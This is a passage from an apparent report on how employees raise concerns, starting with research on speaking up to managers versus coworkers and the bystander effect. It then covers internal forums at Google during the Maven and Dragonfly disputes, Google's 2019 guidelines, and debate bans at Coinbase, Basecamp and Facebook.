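| The listener controlled the resources or the decision | 50% | 37% | 21% |
| The listener could influence others to act | 25% | 23% | 2% |
| The issue mainly affected the speaker's whole unit | 76% | 36% | 27% |
| The speaker had consulted someone else first | 46% | 70% | 11% |

People went to a boss when they wanted a decision. They often went to a coworker to find out whether a concern made sense, to gather support or simply to complain. When people discussed an issue with someone before taking it to their boss, they started with a coworker in 89% of cases. Some wanted to check their facts, and others wanted advice on how to present the problem.

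For the main study, the researchers surveyed 801 employees and managers in 93 branches of nine North American credit unions, which are customer-owned banks. Each branch had 5 to 15 employees. Respondents marked on a list of names the people they spoke up to with ideas or proposals, for example to attract business or improve customer satisfaction. About a year later, senior executives rated each branch's performance.

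Branches performed better when more employees spoke up to the branch manager. A branch where about two more employees did so (one standard deviation) scored roughly 0.4 points higher on performance, and the standard deviation in scores between branches was about one point. Branches also performed better when their manager received suggestions from employees of other branches. These estimates adjust for branch size, the past performance of the manager and staff, and several other differences.

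Branches where coworkers talked more with each other performed worse. On average, 43% of the possible connections between coworkers existed in a branch, and a branch 15 percentage points above that average scored about 0.24 points lower on performance. Performance was also worse where employees took their ideas mainly to one or two colleagues. The tellers' descriptions suggest why. One had wanted to vent, and another said that managers were usually the people able to make changes.

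The link between the amount of coworker talk and performance was too weak to distinguish from zero before the researchers adjusted for other differences. Employees at a badly run branch may also have more to complain about, and the one-year gap doesn't rule out that explanation. How often employees spoke to their manager had almost no relationship with performance. The number of employees who spoke to the manager seems to have mattered more.

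Bank tellers can't rewrite transaction software that a coworker dislikes, but software engineers can often fix the problems their coworkers raise, as when five Google engineers from outside the advertising team fixed its badly targeted advertisements. An engineer's coworkers are also the people most likely to know whether a technical doubt is sound. The harm that Detert and colleagues found in talk among coworkers therefore probably applies less to technical work, while the benefit of reaching someone with the power to act probably still applies.

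Bosses and coworkers can read the same post in an open forum, whereas the researchers treated these audiences separately. An engineer who posts there has spoken to someone with power if the responsible manager reads the post and replies. If only colleagues reply, the thread may feel lively and sympathetic but work much like the tellers' complaints to each other. A company that wants to know whether its forum works should therefore count how many technical questions the people responsible answer, rather than how many posts employees write.

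### When everyone already knows

A widely shared concern may also fail to reach a manager because everyone assumes that someone else has reported it. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, after research on why witnesses to an emergency may be less likely to help when others are present. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect at work.

The researchers first surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company. Employees were less willing to report a problem if they thought their colleagues also knew about it. Because a survey can't establish the cause, the researchers also ran two experiments. One put 163 undergraduates in a hierarchical work setting in a laboratory, and the other gave 440 working adults an imagined workplace situation. The effect appeared in all three studies, even after controlling for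 whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would make a difference, according to Maryland Smith (2019), the business school of two of the researchers. So people who feel safe and think speaking up would make a difference may still keep quiet if they think someone else will speak.

Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest among employees whose coworkers got on well with their managers. In such a team, each person has good reason to think someone has already mentioned the problem. A friendly, open company may therefore be more prone to this kind of silence than a hostile one, where nobody would assume that a coworker had spoken up.

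A simple formula shows how this can cancel the advantage of telling more people. If n people know about a fault and each has a probability p of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. The first two rows compare a small review group with a large channel where each reader feels much less responsible.

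| People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance that anyone reports |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 66% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% |

A group of three people who feel responsible is slightly more likely to report the fault than a group of 50 who mostly don't. The larger group becomes more likely to report it once each member's chance of doing so rises above about 2.1%. With so many people, small changes in how responsible each one feels make a large difference, so opening a channel to everyone can leave a company better or worse off.

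The formula assumes that people decide independently, but employees take cues from each other and from the same executives. If all 50 always made the same choice, the chance that anyone reports would be 2%, the same as for one person. The formula also assumes that everyone already understands the fault. A forum's greatest strength may be that it reaches the one person who can recognize the problem, and the bystander effect does not apply until others recognize it too.

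Hussain and colleagues did not test open forums, but two of them connected their work to online discussion. Maryland Smith's *Rumors, Open Secrets and Tesla's Blind Spot* reports their argument that when many people know about a problem, whether from gossip or the internet, each feels less obliged to raise it and risk a backlash. Anonymous online discussion might therefore hinder reform by making a problem widely known without bringing it to management.

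If a thread records that someone has told the responsible team and shows the team's reply, readers don't have to guess whether the team knows. But a reader who sees 40 expressions of concern and no reply could take them as proof that management already knows.

*You Speak, I Speak*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes research on how employees who speak up can also prompt others to do so. The two findings are compatible, because seeing someone speak up is different from assuming that someone has. An open forum lets employees see colleagues speak up, since everyone can read the posts.

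### What happens on internal social networks

Researchers have studied what changes when companies move workplace conversations onto internal social networks. Jeffrey Treem and Paul Leonardi (2012) reviewed earlier studies in *Social Media Use in Organizations* and highlighted four things the software makes easier. Employees can easily see what colleagues know, do and discuss (visibility), and messages stay available after the conversation ends (persistence). Employees can also edit a message before sharing it, and see connections between people and between people and content.

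A forum is useful for technical doubts because posts are visible and persistent. An engineer in another office can come across a warning that nobody thought to send her, and an investigator can find it two years later. But this also gives people more reason not to write warnings, because a wrong guess on the company network, unlike one made at lunch, may turn up whenever someone searches for the name of the person who made it.

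There is good evidence that such networks help people find expertise. *Ambient Awareness and Knowledge Acquisition* (Leonardi, 2015) compared two groups at a large financial services firm, only one of which used a new internal social network. After six months, the group using it had become 31% more accurate about which colleagues knew what and 88% more accurate about who knew whom. The other group did not improve. Users had learned by seeing their colleagues' everyday messages, most of which were addressed to other people.

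This is probably the strongest argument for open channels in technical work. An engineer who has watched colleagues discuss a system for months knows whom to ask when one of its results looks wrong, and can ask in private, which takes little courage. But Leonardi measured what people knew about each other, not whether they raised more concerns or whether the firm made fewer mistakes.

People also learn to manage what others can see. In *Overcoming the "Ideology of Openness"* (2013), Jennifer Gibbs and two colleagues studied engineers at a high-tech start-up with staff in several locations. The engineers used the company's communication tools to share knowledge, but some also made themselves appear offline to avoid interruptions, and they were selective about what they shared and with whom. Gibbs and her colleagues thought this was often sensible, because people need uninterrupted time and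 some information is confidential. However, a busy public channel can give a misleading picture of what engineers think, since they may be speaking more frankly in private chats.

Vibeke Thøis Madsen, a Danish communication researcher, studied what employees said and what they withheld on a bank's internal network. In *Self-Censorship on Internal Social Media* (2016), she and Piet Verhoeven described employees thinking carefully before they posted. They put off publishing a comment, asked a colleague to read it first, reworded it, chose another channel or wrote only something positive. Some of this improves a post, since a colleague may catch an error. But readers, including managers, see only published comments, so they can't tell how many doubts employees wrote and then deleted.

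Employees at the bank did sometimes challenge management. *A Spiral of Voice?* (2019), by Madsen and Winni Johansen, described how colleagues could support a critical post, which encouraged others to join in and made the post harder for managers to ignore. This is the reverse of the spiral of silence, an older theory in which people who think they are in a minority keep quiet and so make their view look rarer than it is. Like votes on Dory, such support favours complaints that many people understand. A doubt about an obscure calculation might attract no replies because few colleagues could judge it, and its author could easily mistake their silence for disagreement.

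Employees with larger networks seem to speak up more. The Institute for Public Relations' *How Can Developing Information Sharing Networks Engage Employees in the Workplace* reports on a 2022 survey of 400 full-time US employees. Those who exchanged information about their organization with more coworkers, with coworkers at a wider range of levels, or more frequently were more likely to speak up. The survey covered ordinary working relationships rather than any particular software. It also can't show which came first, since outspoken people may get to know more colleagues.

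For *The Conversational Firm* (2016), the sociologist Catherine Turco spent ten months inside a fast-growing software company that was trying to make openness its normal way of working. At TechCo, as she called it, executives shared financial and strategic information with almost everyone, and employees argued about company decisions on an internal wiki. Turco found that the company had opened up discussion far more than decision-making. Executives listened and sometimes changed their minds, but they kept the right to decide. Employees often accepted this, and asked for more formal rules in some areas where the company had tried to do without them.

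That arrangement suits many workplace disputes, since employees may accept a decision they dislike if executives have listened to them and explained it. It protects less well against technical faults. An engineer who has shown that a system is unsafe needs someone to stop the release, and at a company like TechCo, executives would not have to do so, however much employees argued on the wiki.

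## Google's military and China projects and the rules of August 2019

In 2018 Google's employees faced the same limit as TechCo's. They could question executives every week about a military contract but could not make them drop it. That dispute and another the same summer, over a search engine for China, involved thousands of employees and received heavy press coverage. In August 2019 Google tightened its forum rules, and three months later it cut back TGIF.

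### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video, because the drones recorded far more footage than analysts could watch. Google won part of the work in September 2017. The contract ran through another company, ECS Federal, which kept Google's role hidden, according to The Intercept (2018).

A few employees knew about Maven and objected from the start. Tarnoff (2018), in *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon*, interviewed a leader of the later campaign, identified by the pseudonym Kim. Kim said that at least a dozen teams had heard of Maven by January 2018. Objectors from several parts of the company raised their concerns through official channels and with Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, but the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed them. Kowitt (2019), in *Inside Google's Civil War*,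 also found that several senior engineers had raised concerns before most staff knew about the project.

The objectors then described Maven in a post on Google's internal social network. Most employees learned of it in February 2018 through that post and an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron (2018) made the news public on March 6 in a Gizmodo article, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google told them it was supplying open-source software for use on unclassified data. The company said the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

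Colleagues who replied to the post strongly opposed the project, so the employees who had written it helped write an open letter asking Pichai to cancel the contract. About 100 people signed on the first night, and 1,000 had signed in less than 24 hours. Greene defended the contract at an all-hands that day, and 500 or 600 more people signed, followed by another 1,000 the next day. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures by April 4, including those of dozens of senior engineers. It eventually had nearly 5,000, or about 6% of a workforce of 88,000.

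At the all-hands, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid military work asked what voice employees had, besides the question session, to explain why the project was wrong. As Kim remembered it, Brin replied that being allowed to ask the question was her voice, and that very few companies would allow it. Kim agreed with him about other companies. But the woman wanted to know how employees could affect the decision, and Brin said only that they could talk about it.

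The organizers submitted a question about Maven to every all-hands meeting and asked colleagues to vote it up. One group posted new memes about the contract every day, and Kim told Tarnoff that executives began to use the memes as a measure of internal discontent. Others tracked resignations or used an announcement list to update everyone who had signed the letter.

Management responded with more discussion. On April 11 Greene debated the contract with Meredith Whittaker, a Google AI researcher who opposed it, and Vint Cerf, a vice president who had done pioneering internet work at the Defense Department. They debated three times that day for staff in different regions, according to a New York Times report quoted in Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018). At what seem to be the same meetings, Kim recalled, a woman who had worked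 at Google for 13 years told the executives that she no longer trusted them. They answered that ethics was complicated and that they were drafting principles, but could not pause the business in the meantime.

Some of what executives said in these meetings was at best incomplete. Employees could ask Greene about the deal in front of the whole company, but they needed leaked emails to check her statement at TGIF that it was worth "only" $9 million. *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), published by The Intercept, describes an email in which a Google sales executive put the company's share at $15 million over 18 months and wrote that spending was budgeted to reach $250 million a year. The Intercept treated the larger figure as Google's expected revenue, although the email doesn't make clear how much of it would go to Google.

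The campaigners also argued among themselves. Hundreds of employees belonged to an internal thread called "maven conscientious objectors", but few posted. In late May an engineer who was about to leave the company proposed a protest at a Google conference, and a colleague called the engineer an "agent provocateur". HuffPost (2018) reported that human resources then cut off the engineer's access a few hours early because of "recent statements" about the conference. The rest of the thread could see from this that someone outside it was paying attention.

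On June 1 Greene told the cloud division's weekly all-hands that Google would not renew the contract. Six days later the company published AI principles that ruled out weapons. Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that Google would still honour the existing contract. HuffPost dated the end of the work to June 2019, but The Intercept and Kim both gave March 2019, which fits an 18-month contract from September 2017.

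### Why Google dropped Maven

Pichai later played down the protests. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said at a conference that autumn, adding that he had listened to the people who were actually building AI. Many of those people had signed the letter or supported it, so the protests may still have influenced him.

The order of events suggests that visibility mattered. The objectors had spent months using official channels without success. Their arguments were much the same after they posted on the internal network, but thousands more people knew about the contract, and Google gave it up about three months later. The post also preceded the first press report, so the forum probably contributed to both the petition and the press coverage.

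Resignations are harder to assess because the counts differ. In mid-May, Fortune (2018) cited Gizmodo's figure of about a dozen, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported dozens. Google could easily replace that many employees in either case, although losing a specialist can harm a project more than the count suggests. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland, quit because her work would have enabled later stages of Maven.

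Refusing to do the work may have been more effective than leaving. Early in 2018, a group of influential cloud engineers declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts, according to Bloomberg's *Google Engineers Refused to Build Security Tool to Win Military Contracts* (2018). Management can ignore a petition if the people who signed it keep working, but it needs engineers to build a feature before it can sell it.

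At the June meeting, Greene said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Executives had feared bad publicity from the start. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief scientist, warned colleagues by email that the contract would be "red meat to the media". By June the company also faced a letter from more than 700 academics. The most likely explanation is that the forums turned a private objection into a large internal protest, and the prospect of more bad publicity then made the contract not worth keeping.

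### Dragonfly

Google kept its next controversial project off the forums. Dragonfly was a search engine for China that would block results about subjects like human rights and student protests, as the Chinese government required. Executives began discussing it in 2016, and engineers started on a prototype in early 2017. Only a few hundred employees knew about it, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). Managers told some of them that they could lose their jobs if they discussed it with colleagues outside the project. Even teams within Dragonfly had trouble talking to each other about technical problems.

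Google had a formal way to raise doubts, because its legal, privacy and security teams reviewed every new product before launch. In January 2017 the company assigned Dragonfly's privacy review to Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked there for 14 years. The reviewers wanted to know whether hackers could break into the system, whether users would control their own data, and whether users might accidentally reveal information about themselves. By Zunger's account, Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

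In a report of more than a dozen pages, the reviewers concluded that China would expect Google to work as part of its policing and surveillance system, and that the company would find it hard or impossible to legally refuse government requests. Zunger planned to discuss the report with Pichai and other leaders, but they held the meeting in June 2017 without telling him or the security team. He believed this was deliberate. Three other people who worked on Dragonfly supported his account of Beaumont's attitude to the review. Beaumont did not comment, and Google declined to answer questions.

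Zunger's team had the right expertise, followed the proper procedure and put its doubts in writing, but this did not help when the executive in charge of the product resisted the review and the reviewers missed the key meeting. Because Dragonfly was secret, employees who had never heard of it also could not ask Pichai about the report at TGIF, which would have been the usual fallback.

Most employees learned of the project from the press. The Intercept published its first story on August 1, 2018, according to the reporter's own list, *Google China Censored Search Coverage* (Gallagher, 2018). Two days later, executives were restricting information further and employees were "upset and scared", according to The Intercept's *Google Struggles to Contain Employee Uproar Over China Censorship Plans* (2018). In a post quoted in Boing Boing's *Googlers revolt against Google's secret plan to offer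 censored search tools* (2018), one employee who had left the project wrote that a vice president had refused to explain anything about it without a verbal promise of secrecy, which she said was meant to prevent outside leaks.

The Intercept (2018) reported on August 16 that about 1,400 employees had signed an internal letter saying Dragonfly raised "urgent moral and ethical issues" and asking for more disclosure of Google's work in China. Brin and Pichai took questions about the project at TGIF that day. As they spoke, someone in the room or watching the livestream passed their words to a New York Times reporter, who posted them on Twitter. When employees realized this, one stood up and swore at the leaker, and colleagues applauded.

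Colin McMillen, the co-creator of Memegen, told Kowitt "That ruined TGIF forever" and said that nobody would say anything of interest there again, although he opposed Dragonfly himself. Liz Fong-Jones, another prominent activist, also objected to leaks about products because they gave executives a strong reason to share less. But the employees who swore at the leaker knew about Dragonfly only because of an earlier leak.

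According to an internal memo that circulated in September, employees of a Chinese partner company would have "unilateral access" to users' search histories and locations, and could add terms to the censorship blacklist (The Intercept, 2018). Managers told employees who had copies of the memo to delete them.

By then, fourteen human rights groups had condemned the project, and US senators and Vice President Mike Pence had criticized it, according to *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China* (Gallagher, 2018). In late November, a group of employees published an open letter under their own names, opposing technologies "that aid the powerful in oppressing the vulnerable, wherever they may be" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). Pichai called Dragonfly an experiment and said no launch was imminent, but employees on the project had orders to have it ready by April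 2019 at the latest.

By the end of 2018 Google had told all of Dragonfly's staff that it was reassigning them. Press reports that December gave the privacy team much of the credit. The team had discovered that the engineers were using search queries from a Chinese website that Google owned, and after it protested, the engineers lost access to the data. Formal reviewers therefore seem to have set the project back, but only after the press had exposed it, since more than a year of internal review alone had produced no visible result.

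In early 2019, some employees checked what management said against the code they could still read, and found hundreds of recent changes to Dragonfly. Google denied that work on the project was continuing. Engineers may make such changes while tidying up or reusing old code, so the changes didn't prove that the company was lying, but they gave employees a specific question to ask.

### The walkout

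The largest protest was about Google's handling of sexual misconduct, not either project. In late October 2018 the New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, a former executive, $90 million when he left, despite a sexual misconduct accusation against him that the company considered credible. Rubin said the story contained numerous inaccuracies about his employment. Employees organized a walkout in about a week, partly through an internal mailing list, and on November 1 some 20,000 of them left work in 50 cities.

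Twenty thousand people, roughly a fifth of Google's workforce, joined the walkout. Pichai supported it in a memo, and the finance chief, Ruth Porat, took part with her team. In February 2019 Google stopped requiring employees to take employment disputes to private arbitration. By Kowitt's account, this was the only one of the organizers' demands it met. Google refused to put an employee representative on the board.

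Employees won again in April, when Google disbanded a new AI ethics council after staff objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Pressman and Lashinsky (2019), in *A Look Inside the Employee Rebellion at Google*, wrote that management had in many cases done exactly what its workers wanted. Google considered the activists a small, vocal group who did not represent most employees. Its annual staff survey gave it some reason to worry about other employees too, since confidence in Pichai and his team had fallen 18 percentage points in a year, to 74%.

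Two of the walkout's organizers, Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, said that month that Google had retaliated against them. Google denied it. The accusation worried many of the company's site reliability engineers, who keep its most critical services running and had led much of the organizing. After a failure, they hold a "blameless postmortem", a review that avoids punishing anyone so that people will be honest about their mistakes. Tariq Yusuf, a privacy engineer, told Kowitt that this process fails if people can't raise problems safely. There is no evidence that Google punished anyone for a postmortem. But the engineers who reported technical faults were often the same people who objected to company policy, and they might not trust managers to treat the two kinds of complaint differently.

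### The guidelines of August 2019

Pichai emailed employees about new community guidelines on the evening of Thursday, August 22, and Google published them the next day. In the best-known sentence, Google wrote that sharing ideas with colleagues helped build community, while "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story" disrupted the workday. Google added that employees' main responsibility was the work it had hired them to do.

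In the August 2019 rules, Google told employees that it would hold them responsible for their words and that others might attribute their statements to the company, whatever they had intended, Engadget reported. It banned trolling and name-calling, including insults aimed at public figures, according to The Next Web's *Google's new policy forbids employees from having 'raging debates' over politics* (2019). It expected managers to deal with discussions that broke the rules. Google could close a forum, take away someone's right to post or read, or discipline them, according to Human Resources Online's *Google tells employees 'Keep your head down and do your job'*.

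Business Insider saw screenshots of the new flagging tool, which let employees mark a post as confidential, discriminatory, rude, explicit or spam, among other categories. Personnel Today reported that the new central moderation team could take further action over "significant or repeated policy violations".

*Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates* (Morris, 2019) quotes the guidelines as saying that everyone was free to "raise concerns and respectfully question and debate the company's activities". In the next sentences, Google warned employees to speak with "good information" and not to assume that they had the full story. An engineer who wanted to raise a technical doubt had to consider all these rules together.

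| Subject | Google's rule | Possible effect on a technical doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and news | Avoid disruptive debates at work | Small, unless the product handles politics or news |
| Company projects | Question them respectfully and with "good information" | An engineer may wait for proof before posting |
| Google's products | Make no false or misleading statements that could undermine trust | A wrong guess about a fault might break the rule |
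| Internal data | Do not access or leak it improperly | Colleagues may be unable to check the guess |
| Pay, working conditions and breaches of law | Employees may discuss them | Protection only if the fault involves one of these |

The third and fourth rules are hard to reconcile, since Google asked critics to be well informed while limiting what they could read. Few employees could have made informed comments about Dragonfly in 2017, because managers had threatened to fire those who knew about the project if they discussed it. The exception in the last row reflects US labor law, which protects talk about working conditions. It may not cover a warning about a test that gives the wrong answer, which can be dangerous without breaking any law or affecting anyone's pay.

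Google said it was responding to "a year of increased incivility on our internal platforms" and to employees who wanted clearer rules. There was good evidence of incivility, and a company of 100,000 people could hardly rely on volunteers to deal with it. After the Damore memo, colleagues leaked posts by Fong-Jones and other supporters of diversity programmes to right-wing websites, and strangers sent them violent threats. Those targeted repeatedly asked management to stop the leaks, and in January 2018 fifteen current and former employees complained to Wired magazine because they thought management had failed. Kevin Cernekee, a Republican whom Google fired in 2018, also complained of "a lot of bullying" on the message boards.

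Employees who suspected another motive could point to the timing. Google had faced nearly 18 months of internal campaigns, and shortly before the announcement, an employee's post about how the company had treated her before her maternity leave had spread widely among staff, according to HR Dive. Google said the guidelines protected the trust of the billions of people who relied on it for accurate information, MacSurfer reported.

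Both explanations are probably partly right. But Google had already written rules against personal attacks in June 2018, and by May 2019 it had banned slurs and required every online group to have a trained moderator. The need for civility explains the flagging tool and the central team fairly well, but not why employees should be careful about criticizing projects, since someone can be polite and still lack the full story.

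### Restricted documents, firings and a monthly TGIF

In September 2019, weeks after publishing its new limits on speech, Google settled complaints before the NLRB, including one from Cernekee. It admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to post a notice reminding employees that they could discuss pay and working conditions with each other and with the press.

In October, employees found that Google was about to install a browser extension on their work computers. It would react when someone created a calendar event with more than 100 guests or more than ten rooms, and some employees said its purpose was to spot attempts to organize. Google denied this and said the extension was a pop-up reminder to think before filling so many calendars, and collected no personal information. Such a reminder is a plausible response to calendar spam, but it would also have appeared to anyone arranging another walkout.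 After the events of the previous year, many employees were unwilling to trust Google's explanation.

The most serious dispute was over access to documents. Google had been marking more material as need-to-know, and on November 25 it fired four employees, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman, for breaking its data security rules. It told staff that the four had repeatedly searched for and shared information outside the scope of their jobs. It also said that one of them had set up alerts on colleagues' calendars, and that some of those colleagues felt unsafe when they found out. The four had been active in protests, including one against work for the US border agency. They said that any employee could open the material they had read, and that Google was punishing them for organizing.

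In December 2019 Google also fired Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer. She had written a browser notice that told colleagues they had a right to take part in collective action. It appeared when they visited the community guidelines or the website of a consulting firm known for opposing unions. Google said that she had misused her access to a security tool. In December 2020 the NLRB issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully watching and questioning employees and of unlawfully firing Berland and Spiers. The complaint was an accusation that a judge would still have to decide. Google said it was confident that it had acted legally.

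Colleagues have good reason to object if someone tracks their appointments, but Bock's old principle of "default to open" had let engineers read other teams' documents out of curiosity. After the firings, a cautious engineer might not open a document even if they still had access to it.

Google employees also had fewer places to discuss such documents. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, said the company shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after that dispute (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). "It is harder to organize internally now," she said in 2026, soon after Google had signed a new Pentagon deal. Google also closed the public version of its social network in 2019, so fear of organizers may not have been the only reason it closed the internal one.

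Pichai announced in mid-November 2019 that TGIF would become monthly and focus on products and business strategy, with separate town halls for workplace issues. He wrote that people were making a coordinated effort to leak the conversation after every meeting. He also said only about 25% of employees watched TGIF in a given week, down from 80% a decade earlier. Google had told Kowitt that spring that it relied too much on TGIF and had become too large to cover everything in an hour. These were reasonable grounds for change, although guarded answers may have driven some viewers away.

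The Maven campaigners had about a dozen weekly meetings between their first post and Greene's announcement, and they asked about the contract at every one they could. The new schedule would have given them about three. The new agenda might have suited an engineer with a doubt about a product better than the old one, but the engineer could now have to wait a month to raise it, and Google can release a lot of software in that time.

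## Coinbase, Basecamp and Meta limit debate, 2020 to 2026

Google's 2019 guidelines discouraged political arguments but did not ban them. Two smaller companies, Coinbase and Basecamp, soon banned them and paid employees to leave if they disagreed. Facebook, later Meta, which had copied Google's weekly question session, added restrictions over several years.

### Two bans with an exit offer

In 2020 some employees of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, walked out over the company's stance on Black Lives Matter, the movement against racism and police violence. In late September its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced on the company's blog that Coinbase would have an "apolitical culture". He argued that activism distracts a company from its goals and divides its staff, and said that internal strife had hurt productivity at Google and Facebook. He believed most employees wanted work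 to be a refuge from such arguments. He added that people who agree on a problem may disagree on the solution.

Armstrong listed several things that employees would no longer do, including "debate causes or political candidates internally", as quoted that week in Axios' *Crypto firm's "no politics" experiment* (2020). Another copy of the post has "discuss" instead of "debate", but its ban is much narrower because it covers only subjects "unrelated to our mission". Employees could still bring up pay, working conditions and violations of law, and Armstrong made an exception for whistleblowing.

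Armstrong also wrote that he wanted people to "feel safe disagreeing on the work itself". For an engineer with a technical doubt, this is a better rule than Google's, because Armstrong did not ask critics to have "good information" first. But it is hard to decide what counts as the work. Armstrong described Coinbase's mission as bringing economic freedom to people all over the world. He acknowledged that some employees thought this included all forms of equality and justice, while he meant only building an open financial system. An employee who thought a product would harm poorer customers might not have known whether that objection counted as disagreement about the work.

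About 60 people, or 5% of Coinbase's workforce, took an exit package worth four to six months' pay (Roberts, 2020, *Coinbase sees 5% of employees depart in wake of politics controversy*). Armstrong said employees from under-represented groups had not left in disproportionate numbers. However, John Russ, the highest-ranking Black executive, was among those who left (Schlein, Melvin and colleagues, 2024, *Politics and the Workplace*, a Stanford teaching case).

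Basecamp, a project management software company with 57 employees, followed in April 2021. Its chief executive, Jason Fried, banned "societal and political discussions" on the company's own Basecamp account, where the staff worked and talked. He argued that employees should not have to wonder whether staying out of a discussion made them complicit or joining it made them a target. In the published announcement, he suggested that willing colleagues talk on Signal or WhatsApp instead. His co-founder, David Heinemeier Hansson, told staff that they could still discuss politics directly related to the business, such as antitrust, privacy and employee surveillance, and promised a gentle reminder for anyone who slipped up.

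Fried made two other changes that probably matter more to employees with doubts about a product. He abolished committees, and he and Hansson took back responsibility for "negotiating use restrictions and moral quandaries". He also told staff to stop dwelling on past decisions. Managers would make a decision, explain it once and move on. This can prevent repeated arguments, but an engineer who finds a fault after a launch has to reopen a past decision. Fried presumably did not mean to stop bug reports, though he made no explicit exception for new evidence.

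Employees told Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, that partisan politics had little to do with the ban. For years, customer service staff had kept a list of customers' names they found funny, including some Asian and African names. According to Platformer's *What really happened at Basecamp*, two employees apologized on the company's message board on April 13 for adding to the list. They included a diagram by the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, showing how small acts of bias can support extreme violence.

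Hansson agreed that the list was a serious failure and acknowledged that he and Fried had known about it for years. But he thought the diagram linked a list of names to genocide, which made a good-faith discussion impossible. When an employee disagreed, Hansson found an old chat in which that person had joined a discussion of a customer's name, and posted it for the whole company to see. Two colleagues complained to human resources, which took no action against him. Fried announced the ban less than two weeks after the apology.

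The argument about the diagram was plainly political, but the list was a problem with how the company treated its customers, and employees had used an open forum to raise it. They also learned that a founder might search the archive for something to use against a critic. Platformer's *How Basecamp blew up* reported that the founders deleted nearly two decades of internal conversations about a week before the new rules. The deletion would have removed any old warnings about the software in those conversations.

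At an all-hands on April 30, employees questioned the founders for two and a half hours. Fried apologized for announcing the policy in a public blog post before telling everyone at the company, but kept the policy. Within hours, at least 20 people, more than a third of the staff, said they would accept buyouts. They included the heads of design, marketing and customer support, according to ITPro's *Basecamp loses a third of its staff over internal freedom of speech*.

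Both companies' leaders later called their bans a success. Hansson (2022), in *Meta goes no politics at work (and nobody cares)*, described a "night'n'day improvement" and quoted Armstrong saying he would do it again. They may be right that the mood improved, but they were judging their own decision after many of its opponents had left, and a quieter forum can't show whether employees still report problems.

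### Workplace and Facebook's first rules

Facebook had been much more open to begin with. It told new employees to "Be Open", and it ran most of its internal business on Workplace, its own social network for businesses. *Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021), an article in The Verge, reports that a former employee who joined the hardware group was amazed to see detailed plans for unannounced products that he had nothing to do with. Until around 2016, Zuckerberg regularly shared sensitive information at the weekly question session, and it rarely leaked. The company grew from 17,000 employees at the end of 2016 to more than 68,000 by November 2021.

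Abortion was the first topic Facebook singled out. Under its 2019 Respectful Communication Policy, employees could not post opinions on whether abortion was right or wrong, or debate its availability, on official work channels. Nor could they share a personal experience to persuade anyone, though they could discuss one privately with a trusted colleague for support. Janelle Gale, then vice president for human resources, said in May 2022 that even a respectful opinion on abortion could leave colleagues feeling targeted for their gender or religion. Fortune reported that the company was also worried about hostile-environment claims.

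Axios asked whether the rule covered product decisions, such as how to moderate posts about abortion or respond when police ask for users' information. Facebook declined to answer. This uncertainty was a more serious problem for employees than the ban on opinions. If a moderation system were wrongly deleting medical advice about abortion, an engineer who noticed could not describe the fault without mentioning abortion.

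Larger arguments began in late May 2020, during protests over police violence, when President Trump posted "When the looting starts, the shooting starts" and Zuckerberg left the post up. Some employees stopped work in a virtual walkout on June 1, and Zuckerberg took questions from staff the next day. Fortune (2020) reported that Timothy Aveni, a software engineer, resigned and accused Zuckerberg of lying about where he would draw the line. Facebook fired another employee, Brandon Dail, for using Twitter to criticize a coworker who had declined to make a statement. According to Gizmodo, Dail accepted that he had broken the company's respect policy but stood by what he had written.

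Zuckerberg told staff he was worried about the "vitriol" in their debates, and that the company would fire anyone who bullied colleagues into taking a position. That rule is reasonable, but Facebook's treatment of another post that summer is harder to defend.

In July a senior engineer posted evidence on Workplace that Facebook staff were giving prominent conservative accounts special help in removing fact-checks from their content. Facebook removed the post under its "respectful communication policy", according to the BuzzFeed text quoted in Daring Fireball's *Facebook Fired an Employee Who Collected Evidence of Right-Wing Pages* (2020). The company also restricted access to the material he had cited and fired him in August, BuzzFeed News reported. Facebook denied firing him over the post.

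The engineer questioned whether the fact-checking system worked as the company claimed, and colleagues could have checked his evidence. He may have described particular employees harshly or misunderstood why they had stepped in, but Facebook could have asked him to remove the names. After it also closed the records, nobody outside the responsible teams could find out whether he was right.

In September 2020 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would move discussion of "charged topics" into dedicated groups with clear rules and strong moderation, so that employees could choose whether to see it. The company also banned political images from employees' profile pictures, after many had changed theirs to a black square or a raised fist, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Tightens Internal Rules Surrounding Employee Debates* (2020).

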